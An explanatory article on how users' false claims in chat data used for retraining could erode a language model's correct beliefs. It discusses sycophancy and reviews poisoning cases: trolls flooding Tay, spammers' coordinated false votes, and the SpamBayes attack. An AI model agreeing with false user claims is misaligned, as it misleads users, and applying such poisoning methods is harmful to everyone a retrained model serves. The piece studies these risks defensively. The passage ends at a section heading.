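# How users' false claims in chat data can change what a language model believes

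## What would it mean for users to erode a model's correct beliefs?

Companies that run AI assistants keep some of their users' conversations and use some of those to train later versions. These conversations, together with ratings and usage records, are called *deployment data*. If many users state the wrong answer to a question, a later version could in principle lose a fact that an earlier version had right.

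The capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people assume it is Sydney, which is bigger and better known. Suppose thousands of users tell an assistant that Sydney is the capital, some in passing while planning a trip and others to correct the assistant after it answers "Canberra". The company then trains the next version partly on these chats. When someone who has never discussed Australia with the assistant opens a new chat and asks for the capital, does the new version still answer Canberra, and does it favour that answer as strongly as the old one did?

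### Weights and context

The assistant runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights and its context. Training sets the weights, which are billions of numbers, and ordinary use does not change them. The context is the text the model is processing at that moment, including the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. Türkoğlu explains in *Large Language Models* (2026) that instructions and examples in the context can change a model's answers without changing its weights, whereas further training changes the weights.

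A user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia can change a model's reply just by adding that claim to the context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) gave 31 open models, many of them small, prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the true one. On average, the models returned the capital they had memorised only about 30% of the time, though larger models tended to do so more often.

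The false claim about London doesn't carry over to a new chat, and the model may not believe it deeply even in the original one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, put false facts into a model's standing instructions, using the most convincing wording they could find. The model used the facts in its work, but often dropped them when the researchers told it to scrutinise its beliefs or had a second model argue with it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when a smaller model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

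OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory may bring relevant information from a user's past conversations into new ones. If a user insisted in March that Sydney is Australia's capital, the claim might be in the context again in June, but only for that user. To affect other users, it has to change the model's weights through *retraining*, which here means any later change to the weights, from a nightly update to a whole new training run.

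### The kinds of training

*Pretraining* comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and training adjusts the weights after each error to make the actual next token more likely. The K2 Team, which builds open models at an Abu Dhabi university, reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that its largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and that this stage supplies most of a model's knowledge. A model presumably learns about Canberra at this stage, from the atlases, news reports and encyclopaedia entries that mention it.

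*Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model on example requests paired with good replies. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it mostly teaches format and the beginnings of following instructions. *Preference tuning* makes responses that people rated well more likely and those they rated badly less likely. Often a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's judgements, scores the responses. Lambert also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a piece of code.

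*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this work, says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, supervised fine-tuning gives it form and preference tuning gives it taste. This division is not strict, so chats and ratings added after pretraining may change the facts a model states as well as its manner. When Slocum and colleagues trained a finished chat model further on invented documents, the model kept many of the false facts when challenged, although those that contradicted basic world knowledge were more fragile. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that ratings can make a model give a false answer to people who never suggested it.

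How exposed a model is to users' false claims depends on the mix of training methods. The same guide notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. The K2 Team describes a similar approach for its largest model, with automatically scored reinforcement learning followed by supervised fine-tuning. If a program scores code by checking whether it runs, there is no obvious way for a user's opinion about Australia to affect the score. But Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning.

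### What counts as a belief

A *model's belief*, in the sense needed here, is the answer it favours on a factual question, across wordings, when no user has suggested one. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, turn this into a number. They pair each true answer with a plausible false rival (for the capital of France, Paris and Marseille) and compute

log p(true answer | question) − log p(false rival | question)

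where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. A positive result means the model prefers the truth.

The size of the log ratio matters as well as its sign. In a hypothetical example, the earlier version of a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.03, a ratio of 30 to 1 in favour of the truth, or 3.4 on the natural log scale. The next version gives Canberra 0.60 and Sydney 0.30, which is 2 to 1, or 0.7. Canberra is still the top answer, so a test that checked only the top answer would record no change. But assistants usually choose their words with some randomness, and this one would now tell about three people in ten that the capital is Sydney. *Belief erosion* is this kind of fall, from one trained version to the next, in how strongly a model favours a correct answer, with a complete switch to Sydney as the extreme case.

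The choice of rival matters too. If users have been saying Sydney, a comparison of Canberra with Melbourne could miss the damage.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the form of the question but kept the false statement fixed, the share of memorised answers moved by as much as 95 percentage points. All of those prompts contained a false claim, and answers to neutral questions may well vary less. Still, the answer to a single phrasing is weak evidence of what a model believes. Churina and colleagues use many phrasings, including direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), whose *The MASK Benchmark* tests models for lying, ask about each fact three times without pressure and add two indirect yes-or-no questions. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.

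Users can erode a model's correct belief only if the model already held it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that their smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the prompt contained no false claim. If one of those models named a wrong author after retraining, that would not be erosion.

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. *Are language models rational?*, a philosophical paper from 2024, argues that correct answers do not establish that they do. A model that can tell you Paris is the capital of France may well have internal states that represent the world, but a belief is a particular kind of representation, one that is defective if it is not true. The paper therefore finds it too simple to argue that models know such facts and must have beliefs because knowledge is a kind of belief. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) allowed that models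 may not have beliefs in the sense that people do, but still measured what it called their beliefs.

When Sutradhar and Roger write that a model believes something, they mean that it behaves as if it does, and most experimenters use the word in the same way. This usage doesn't require a view on whether models have minds. It is useful if it helps to predict behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, one of them kidney-disease screening. A single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well for the most capable models, but much less well for weaker ones. This suggests that a capable model's answers to differently worded questions tend to be consistent with one another, although the result applies only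 loosely to settled facts like capitals because the questions concerned uncertain judgements.

### Giving way, agreeing by habit, and losing the fact

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital and the assistant agrees. That one reply could have three quite different explanations.

The model may have given way within the chat, without any retraining. In that case, its weights favour Canberra, but the user's claim outweighed them. To detect this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four leading models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a claim in favour of a wrong answer, using only questions the models otherwise got right. In a broader comparison, Claude Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, but half of those suggestions were designed to be correct, so these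 are not rates of agreeing with falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues see giving way as a failure of a useful ability. A model should revise its answer when it gets good new information, but it goes wrong when it gives a bare assertion too much weight. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, also call such shifts changes in "belief", comparing a model's answer in an empty context with its answer after a long conversation. Under the definition used here, only the answer in the empty context counts as the model's belief.

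Retraining may instead have taught the model *sycophancy*, a general habit of agreeing with a user's stated view because the user holds it, even when it is false. The model will then agree with users who say Australia's capital is Sydney, and may equally agree with users who say it is Melbourne, but it still answers Canberra when asked neutrally. This harms users who are already mistaken by confirming their mistake, but it doesn't teach anyone else anything false about Australia.

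Finally, the model may have lost its hold on the fact, so that it gives the false answer to someone who never suggested it. Only this is belief erosion. In idealised form, the replies would look like this:

| | Neutral question | User says Sydney | User says Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, standing firm | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Later version, agrees by habit | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
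| Later version, belief eroded | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |

The last two rows are the same in the middle column, so a test that always states the user's view cannot detect erosion. Researchers who study sycophancy also have to separate it from mistaken belief and ignorance. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model would have answered differently without the user's opinion. By that standard, the eroded model in the bottom row is not sycophantic when it agrees about Sydney, because it would have given the same answer anyway. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) restricts its sycophancy data to facts that a model judges correctly, since a model that does not know a fact may agree with a falsehood out of ignorance.

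A real model may fit more than one row. For example, the same chats could both teach it to agree with users more and weaken its preference for Canberra.

### From a user's claim to a stranger's answer

The Sydney chats can erode the belief only if five things happen in order: users make the claim, the company keeps the chats for training, the chats remain after selection, they produce a training signal in favour of Sydney, and the effect extends to neutral questions. If any of these fails to happen, these chats won't erode the belief, though something else might.

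To erode a model's correct belief, a false claim has to appear often enough in the chat data, and in a form that training can pick up. The claim that Sydney is Australia's capital is a good candidate because so many people make the same mistake. Errors that differ from user to user would push the model toward different answers.

Whether the company may use a chat depends largely on settings and on what users do. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models when a user's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Anthropic may train on chats that users have rated, reported, or otherwise allowed it to use. A user who disputes the answer "Canberra" and presses thumbs-down is therefore more likely to get the chat into the training data than one who doesn't rate it.

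The next step is selection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions deduplication and classification among the methods for cleaning training data in general. Deduplication alone might reduce ten thousand near-identical chat messages about Sydney to a handful. Removing false claims is harder, because sometimes the user is right and the model is out of date. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a model whose training data stop before the 2026 men's football World Cup final will name Argentina as champions, and a user who says the champions are now Spain is correct. A filter that removed every chat in which a user contradicted the model would also remove this correction.

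A chat that makes it into the training data erodes a correct belief only if training on it pushes the weights toward the false claim. Developers can choose which parts of a text a model learns to predict, and in supervised fine-tuning they commonly include the assistant's replies and leave out the user's messages. Suppose a user said that Australia's capital is Sydney. If the assistant politely held to Canberra, training on its reply teaches the model the correct answer, whatever the user thought. If the assistant agreed with the user, training on its reply teaches the model that the capital is Sydney, or at least to say so after a user has said it. Training on the whole transcript would also teach the model to predict the user's false claim. In preference tuning, a thumbs-down on the correct reply counts against answering Canberra.

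The effect must also appear with users who state no opinion. In every Sydney chat, the user said that Australia's capital is Sydney, so a model could fit these chats by learning to agree with such users while still answering Canberra to everyone else. The developer can test for this by asking neutral questions of the versions before and after retraining. Even if the answers change, the Sydney chats may not be the cause, because a new version usually differs from the old one in many other ways. To find out, the developer would need a second copy of the new version, trained in the same way but without the Sydney chats.

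## How do conversations with users become training data?

King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six leading American AI developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on some of the conversations people have with the consumer versions of their assistants. The companies explain fairly clearly whose chats they may use, but they reveal much less about which chats they pick and how much weight they give them in training.

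### Whose chats the companies may use

The rules for consumers appear in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and Microsoft and Meta publish similar explanations. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) covers Meta's opt-outs, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes those of xAI. In outline:

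| Company and assistant | When it may train on consumer chats | How a user can keep a chat out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | By default on personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat |
| Anthropic, Claude | If the user's settings allow it | Refuse in the privacy settings, or use an incognito chat |
| Google, Gemini | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turn the setting off, or use a temporary chat |
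| Microsoft, Copilot | By default for signed-in adults outside six excluded countries | Opt out in the privacy settings |
| Meta, Meta AI | Whenever people use its AI features | Delete the chat; opt out, in Brazil and Europe only (as of 2024) |
| xAI, Grok | Depends on the logged-in user's choice | Refuse when logged in |

An opt-out usually covers only later chats. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company will not train on "new conversations" after a user opts out, and Microsoft promises the same. A user who told ChatGPT in March that Sydney is the capital of Australia and opted out in June may already have supplied a training example.

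Until Anthropic changed its rules in 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if users had turned on a setting that allowed it, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the new terms as giving users a choice. New users would choose when they signed up, and after 8 October 2025 existing users had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Wheeler, who follows such changes for the Open Terms Archive, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now train on chats unless the user disabled the setting. The two accounts are compatible, but the default affects how much data the company gets, since many people leave settings as they find them.

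The new terms also lengthened storage. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user changes the period, but it keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. A true statement can therefore become outdated before a company trains on it. For example, someone who told Claude in July 2026 that Spain were the men's football world champions was right, but another team may win the title in 2030, a year before Anthropic's five-year storage period ends.

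Rating a response can override a user's choice to opt out of training. If a ChatGPT user has turned training off but presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation around a rating for up to five years, and may train on it after removing the link to the user's identity. When Keep Activity is off, Google collects the feedback and the last 24 hours of the user's chats. xAI (2024) reserved the right to collect ratings from people who had opted out of training, in a privacy policy it has since replaced. A user who presses thumbs-up because they like a packing list may therefore also submit an earlier message that wrongly called Sydney the capital of Australia.

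Business customers get different terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT's business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces, or on its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic may train on a commercial customer's chats if the customer sends feedback or otherwise allows it. Microsoft does not train on the chats of people who sign in with a work or school account. These exclusions probably keep some of the best corrections out of training, while mistakes such as a holidaymaker's about Australia can still go in. A pharmacist who corrects an assistant about a drug, for example, may well be using an employer's account, whose contract excludes the chat from training.

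Some of these limits changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas, Google disclosed in March that it can train on chats that users import from other companies' assistants, so a false claim first made to ChatGPT could reach a Gemini model. OpenAI may now use content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, to improve its models even if the user has turned training off. Meta changed its terms in May, and ConductAtlas (2026) found no opt-out in the added language. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists changes in January and July 2026, neither of which removed users' control over training.

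### How companies choose among the chats

The companies do not disclose in these policies what share of eligible chats they keep, whether they favour rated chats, whether they discard chats in which the user disputes an answer, or how many times they train on each chat. These choices affect the risk of erosion. Ten thousand chats about Sydney would matter little if the company kept one in a thousand and gave those a small weight, but they could matter a good deal if it sought out chats in which users had expressed dissatisfaction.

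A few details are public. Meta removes duplicates and low-quality content from its datasets. Google has human reviewers read "a subset of chats", judge whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. If a user names the wrong capital of Australia, a reviewer who knows the right one could turn the chat into an example of how to answer correctly. The reviewer has to recognise the mistake, though, which is harder with drug interactions than with capitals.

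Regulation has not added much detail so far. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose information about their training data. PYMNTS, a trade publication, found that OpenAI and Anthropic named no specific datasets in their first disclosures, only broad categories, including data from users who had not opted out. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), xAI sued over the law on 29 December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to disclose proprietary datasets.

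Even the stage of training that uses chats is often unclear. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users among the company's main sources and says that different types of information may be used at different stages, but it doesn't say which types are used at which stages. This matters because the training method determines what a model can learn from a chat.

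### Four ways to train on one chat

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The assistant answers Canberra, the user objects that it is Sydney, and the assistant apologises and agrees. A company could train on this chat in at least four ways.

It could treat the transcript as ordinary text, as in pretraining. The model would then learn to predict all of it, including the question, the correct answer, the false correction and the apology. This is the only one of the four methods that trains the model to produce the user's words. It isn't obvious how much this would change the model's own answers, because a transcript normally marks who is speaking, and a model can learn that users often say Sydney without learning to give that answer itself.

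The company could instead pick out assistant replies as examples to imitate, which is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage as training on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Developers commonly use *loss masking* here. The loss is a measure of how badly the model predicted a text, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. With a mask, the loss is

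loss = − Σ mₜ × log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the chat and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The developer sets m to 1 for the assistant's tokens and to 0 for the user's. The user's message is still among the "earlier tokens", so the model reads it and learns how to reply to it, but gets no practice in writing it.

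The mask doesn't remove the false claim from the apology, because the apology is the assistant's own reply. If the developer trains on both of the assistant's replies, the model is also trained to answer the plain question with "Canberra". If the developer keeps only the final reply because the user seemed to accept it, the model is trained only on the false answer.

The claim can also become separated from the person who made it. Suppose a user calls Sydney the capital of Australia at the start of a long chat about a holiday, and twenty messages later the assistant writes an itinerary with two days "in the capital, Sydney". Developers may shorten long chats before training. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, cut long histories to the last five messages. If a developer trained on the itinerary after such a cut, the model would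 be trained to repeat the false claim without seeing that a user had made it. That is much closer to belief erosion than agreeing with a user is.

A third method uses ratings for preference tuning, which again changes the probability of the assistant's words. OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, and it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to them in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT at the time. A thumbs-down on "Canberra" makes that reply less likely but doesn't include an alternative, so the lost probability could go to "Sydney", "Melbourne" or a vaguer reply. A thumbs-up on the apology is more specific because it rewards the false answer itself.

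The last method treats the user's next message as implicit feedback, so it doesn't need a feedback button. For example, a user who writes "No, it's Sydney" has disapproved of the previous answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure how much more or less likely each token of the original reply becomes once the model is given that message, and train on the difference. The training makes parts of the model's earlier reply more or less probable, and uses the user's message only as context.

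A developer could also have a model use the objection to write a better reply, and then train on that reply. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested the rewriting step on 1,000 cases from real conversations. A large model's revision addressed the complaint 89% of the time with the user's feedback and 70% of the time without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. This suggests that users' objections contain information the models would not find on their own. But another model judged whether the revisions had addressed the feedback, and on the real conversations its judgements agreed only weakly with a human check. The researchers also note that addressing the feedback doesn't guarantee solving the problem. If a user had wrongly insisted on Sydney, a revision that said Sydney could have counted as a success.

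### How often users give feedback

Because the companies do not publish their chats, researchers rely on public collections. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. WildFeedback is a curated subset of about 20,000 of those conversations. ShareLM gathers many open datasets of conversations between people and models.

Kleine Buening and colleagues report that about 6,000 conversations in WildFeedback consist of one prompt and one reply. Those users may have been satisfied or may have given up, but they left no next message to learn from. The other 14,000 conversations supplied around 50,000 replies with a message after them. Many of those messages could be new requests, so the share of conversations with a follow-up is only an upper limit on the share with implicit feedback. That limit may not hold outside this subset, because the conversations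 in it were selected.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to find user feedback in the English part of ShareLM and sort it into positive feedback and four negative kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error with a correction (for example, "No, it's Sydney"), pointing one out without a correction ("That's wrong"), and asking for clarification. Pointing out an error without correcting it gives the developer much less information.

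Much of this feedback concerns one person's wishes. A user may ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it should have been vegan, which is no reason to give everyone a vegan recipe. The researchers set aside the positive feedback and had a second model judge which of the rest should apply to all future users with the same question. It accepted 47.9%. A human reviewer checked 165 of its verdicts and found 86.1% correct. This filter would remove the vegan complaint, but it might keep a false correction about Australia's capital, because such a correction would apply to everyone if it were true. Neither study's figures show how often users correct assistants in everyday use or how often those corrections are false.

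### How soon a claim could reach a new version

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. At that pace, a false claim that is widespread in the spring could in principle affect the version people use that summer. OpenAI does not say how recent the chats used for each update were, so the real delay could be longer.

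A company can collect chat data continuously without continuously retraining its model. Meta adds people's interactions with its AI features to its datasets on what it calls a "rolling, ongoing basis", but a released model's weights stay the same until Meta trains on the new data and replaces the model.

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues can update a model as soon as the user's next message arrives, though their tests on real conversations used stored logs. A company that used this method on a public assistant would have very little time to check a user's correction before it affected the answers other people get.

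How long an error lasts depends partly on where each update starts. OpenAI describes post-training as beginning from a pretrained base model. If an update starts again from the same base, it does not inherit the weights produced by the last round of chats, so a false claim from that round survives only if it is still in the training data. It could be there because the company reused the old chats, or because a model that had picked up the claim wrote some of the new examples.

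### Chat memory

An assistant's memory feature adds stored notes or earlier chats to one user's context without training the model. Microsoft gives the example of asking Copilot to remember that you like gardening, but a user could also ask it to remember the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Copilot might then repeat the claim to that user for months, though the user could stop this by deleting the note. If a company has already trained a model on a chat, deleting the chat doesn't undo the change to the model's weights.

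The settings for memory and training are separate too. OpenAI has a control for each, and Microsoft lets people turn training off while Copilot still remembers details about them. With memory on and training off, a user's false claim carries over from chat to chat but stays out of the training data.

When memory and training are both turned on, stored notes can affect the training data. For example, a stored note might lead the assistant to call Sydney the capital of Australia in a new chat where the user never raised the subject. The company may then train on that chat, and unless the training example includes the note, the assistant will appear to have made the claim unprompted.

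Memory also makes it harder to test for erosion from an ordinary account. If ChatGPT tells a user that Australia's capital is Sydney, the cause may be a memory saved last year rather than a change in the model. A temporary chat alone does not rule this out, because OpenAI allows temporary chats to use existing memories. The user has to turn personalisation off before asking.

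## What happened to earlier systems that learned from their users?

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a warning about letting the public teach an AI system, but nobody outside Microsoft knows how much Tay learned from its users. Meta published much more about BlenderBot 3, including the results of retraining it on its users' conversations. Email providers have a longer record, because spammers have been submitting false votes to their spam filters for years.

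### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company's pitch, quoted in Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." A few hours later, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of launch, by which time Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

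When a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it repeated whatever came next, and Zeus News reported that many of its nastiest tweets were copies of this kind. These copies required no learning, and dictating a tweet to Tay didn't change how it answered the next person.

Other tweets are harder to explain. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The report in the AI Incident Database attributes this language to the trolls. That is plausible, but Tay's original training text could have contained the same associations, and there is no record of how Tay would have answered before the trolls arrived. Microsoft's staff may also have written some replies. Tay gave several users almost identical answers condemning Gamergate, an online harassment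 campaign, and Wikipedia cites Gizmodo's view that it seemed "hard-wired" to do so.

Microsoft's account leaves it unclear how much of Tay's output came from learning. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. PCWorld pointed out that Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who wrote the statement, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that Tay also added the phrases it repeated to its vocabulary, but Microsoft did not confirm this. The AI Incident Database's report describes the repeat function as built in, while Wikipedia says the public does not know whether Microsoft built it or Tay learned it.

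Tay made false factual claims. Fortune quotes a tweet that began "Bush did 9/11". Tay may have been repeating a sentence a user dictated, stating something it had learned from users, or saying something it would have said before the trolls arrived. We can't tell which without its answers to neutral questions from before and after they arrived.

### BlenderBot 3 at launch

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022 to study how such a system could improve by talking to the public. The language model had 175 billion parameters and could search the web and store notes about the person it was talking to.

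*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta collected feedback. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message. After a thumbs-down they chose a reason from a short menu, and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. One reason, "Nonsensical / Incorrect", covered both gibberish and fluent false statements, so Meta could not count factual errors from the menu alone.

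Most of the safeguards concerned offensive language. A separate classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. It gave prepared answers on topics such as self-harm and covid. Meta also kept the model's weights fixed while people talked to it, planning to retrain in large batches later. Shuster and colleagues warned that people might use the feedback to teach the model "erroneous reasoning, misinformation, toxic or other undesirable behavior". They said nobody should deploy a retrained version before studying the effect on its safety.

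BlenderBot 3 was making false statements within days of its release. Gruber (2022) quotes a Business Insider exchange in which a reporter started a new chat and asked who the current president was. The bot named Donald Trump and added that Joe Biden had run in 2020 "but lost", although Biden had been president for a year and a half. *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke, 2022) reported the same error from CNN's conversations with the bot. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) described screenshots in which it also repeated antisemitic stereotypes.

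The timing shows that users had not taught the bot these things, although Hearing's article said that the technology "learns from conversations it has" and Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) compared it with Tay. In an update dated 8 August, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) said the company had collected 70,000 conversations from the demo that it "will use" to improve the model, so it had not yet trained on them. The Business Insider reporter had only just opened the chat, so the claim did not come from earlier messages in it either.

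The error more likely came from the model's pretraining text or from a web page. BlenderBot 3 often copied information from search results, and Shuster and colleagues acknowledged that this could introduce errors when a page was wrong or out of date. The answer about the president read like an encyclopaedia entry from before 2021, mentioning a four-year term and the electoral college. Whatever its source, the model gave a false answer to a neutral question before it had been trained on any of the demo's conversations. If Meta had tested only a later, retrained version, it might have blamed users for the error.

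Meta kept the public demo of BlenderBot 3 open and went on collecting data, whereas Tay had been suspended. Meta defended its decision to hold a public demonstration (Meyer, 2022). The company said that users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

### Retraining on BlenderBot's conversations

The next year, Meta researchers Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) published the results of retraining in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They trained an updated model, BlenderBot 3x, from a pool of more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

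About 30% of users counted as adversarial or toxic, based on a classifier that flagged offensive messages. If it flagged more than 5% of the messages in a conversation, the conversation counted as adversarial. Someone who politely insisted that Sydney was the capital of Australia would have counted as an ordinary user. Hostility also depended on publicity. In a small trial before the launch, when the press had not yet covered the bot, people were much less adversarial and talked much less about divisive politics.

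Paid workers then judged a sample of messages, and in ordinary conversations they rated 75% of the humans' messages and 86% of the bot's as good. In adversarial conversations, the figures were 46% and 77%. So a model that imitated its users would have become worse on average.

The users' ratings contained some information, but not much. The paid workers approved of 90% of the replies that users had liked, 83% of the replies that nobody had rated, and 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical. Some of those users may have been trolls, though the researchers thought much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was genuine. People also often disagree about whether a reply in a casual chat is good.

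Xu and colleagues used these judgements to train reward models with two labels, good and bad. A model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings matched the paid workers' judgements on 80.7% of test replies. One trained on about 23,000 paid judgements matched them on 88.8%, although the users had supplied four times as many ratings. The comparison favours the paid judgements, since the test also treated the paid workers' opinions as the correct answers. Combining the paid judgements with a cleaned version of the users' ratings raised agreement slightly, to 89.2%.

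The researchers next compared several ways of training a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the bot on the conversations. For replies labelled bad, they used a method that makes each token less likely relative to an alternative to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

| What they added to training | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% |
| Users' messages, as text to imitate | 79.0% |
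| All the bot's own replies | 84.2% |
| The bot's replies, with users' thumbs | 85.1% |
| The bot's replies, labelled by a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% |
| The bot's replies, labelled by the main reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round on the new model's replies | 94.5% |

The main reward model learned from paid raters' judgements, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and existing safety datasets. The same model also did the scoring, which probably makes the results in the last two rows look better than they are.

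Training on users' own words made the bot worse, but it can help in other settings. Xu and colleagues point to LIGHT, an online fantasy game in which players chat in character with a model. Training on the players' messages improved that model a lot. The players and the model had the same job, and the game gave players points for doing it well. An assistant has a different job from the people who ask it for help, so they don't want it to imitate their requests.

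Paid workers rated 94.4% of the full-size BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, up from 85.3% for the original. When Meta put it on the public site, users liked a larger share of its replies and disliked a smaller share, but marked slightly more as nonsensical. Hostile users did not ruin the model, and as a precaution against them, the researchers had discarded replies that their classifiers labelled good if the user in the conversation had sent unsafe messages.

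However, the researchers did not separately test whether BlenderBot 3x was more or less factually accurate than its predecessor. Meta had run a similar test on the original version, in which paid workers marked 2.1% of its replies as factually incorrect. The follow-up instead reported an overall verdict on each reply and reasons such as "off topic", "nonsensical" and "repeating".

An overall verdict can hide a decline in one quality. When the small model in these experiments learned from the main reward model's labels, its general score rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers suggested that the reward mixed safety with many other qualities, and that some approved replies might have been unsafe. After they added training examples specifically about safety, the share rose above 99%. Factual accuracy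 could decline unnoticed in the same way if people approve of replies for being friendly and relevant.

### False votes in spam filters

Email providers ask users to report spam that reaches the inbox and to mark legitimate messages in the spam folder as "not spam", and they train their filters on these labels. A user who marks a fraudulent message as "not spam" makes a false claim that goes more or less directly into training. Giving a language model a thumbs-down for answering "Canberra" is similar, since in both cases a person tells the system that a correct judgement was wrong.

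In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. Filters then treated those messages as legitimate, which let the spammers' machines keep sending for longer. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that voted in suspiciously similar ways and found 1.1 million that criminals might have taken over.

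The practice continued at Gmail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google security researcher, describes advanced groups of spammers reporting "massive amounts" of spam as legitimate. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts to shift the filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how far any of them moved it, so the attempts are evidence that people will organise false feedback on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it works against a well-defended system.

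A 2008 experiment gives a better idea of what could happen without defences. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled messages, and made it useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. They could also target the attack so that a victim stopped receiving particular legitimate emails.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, and running a new filter alongside the old one to see how much its decisions have changed. He also recommends a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of messages that a new filter must classify correctly before its release. An AI company could similarly test each new version of its model on a list of settled facts, such as the capital of Australia, before releasing it. The test would miss changes to facts not on the list unless a listed fact had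 changed along with them.

### How far these cases apply to facts

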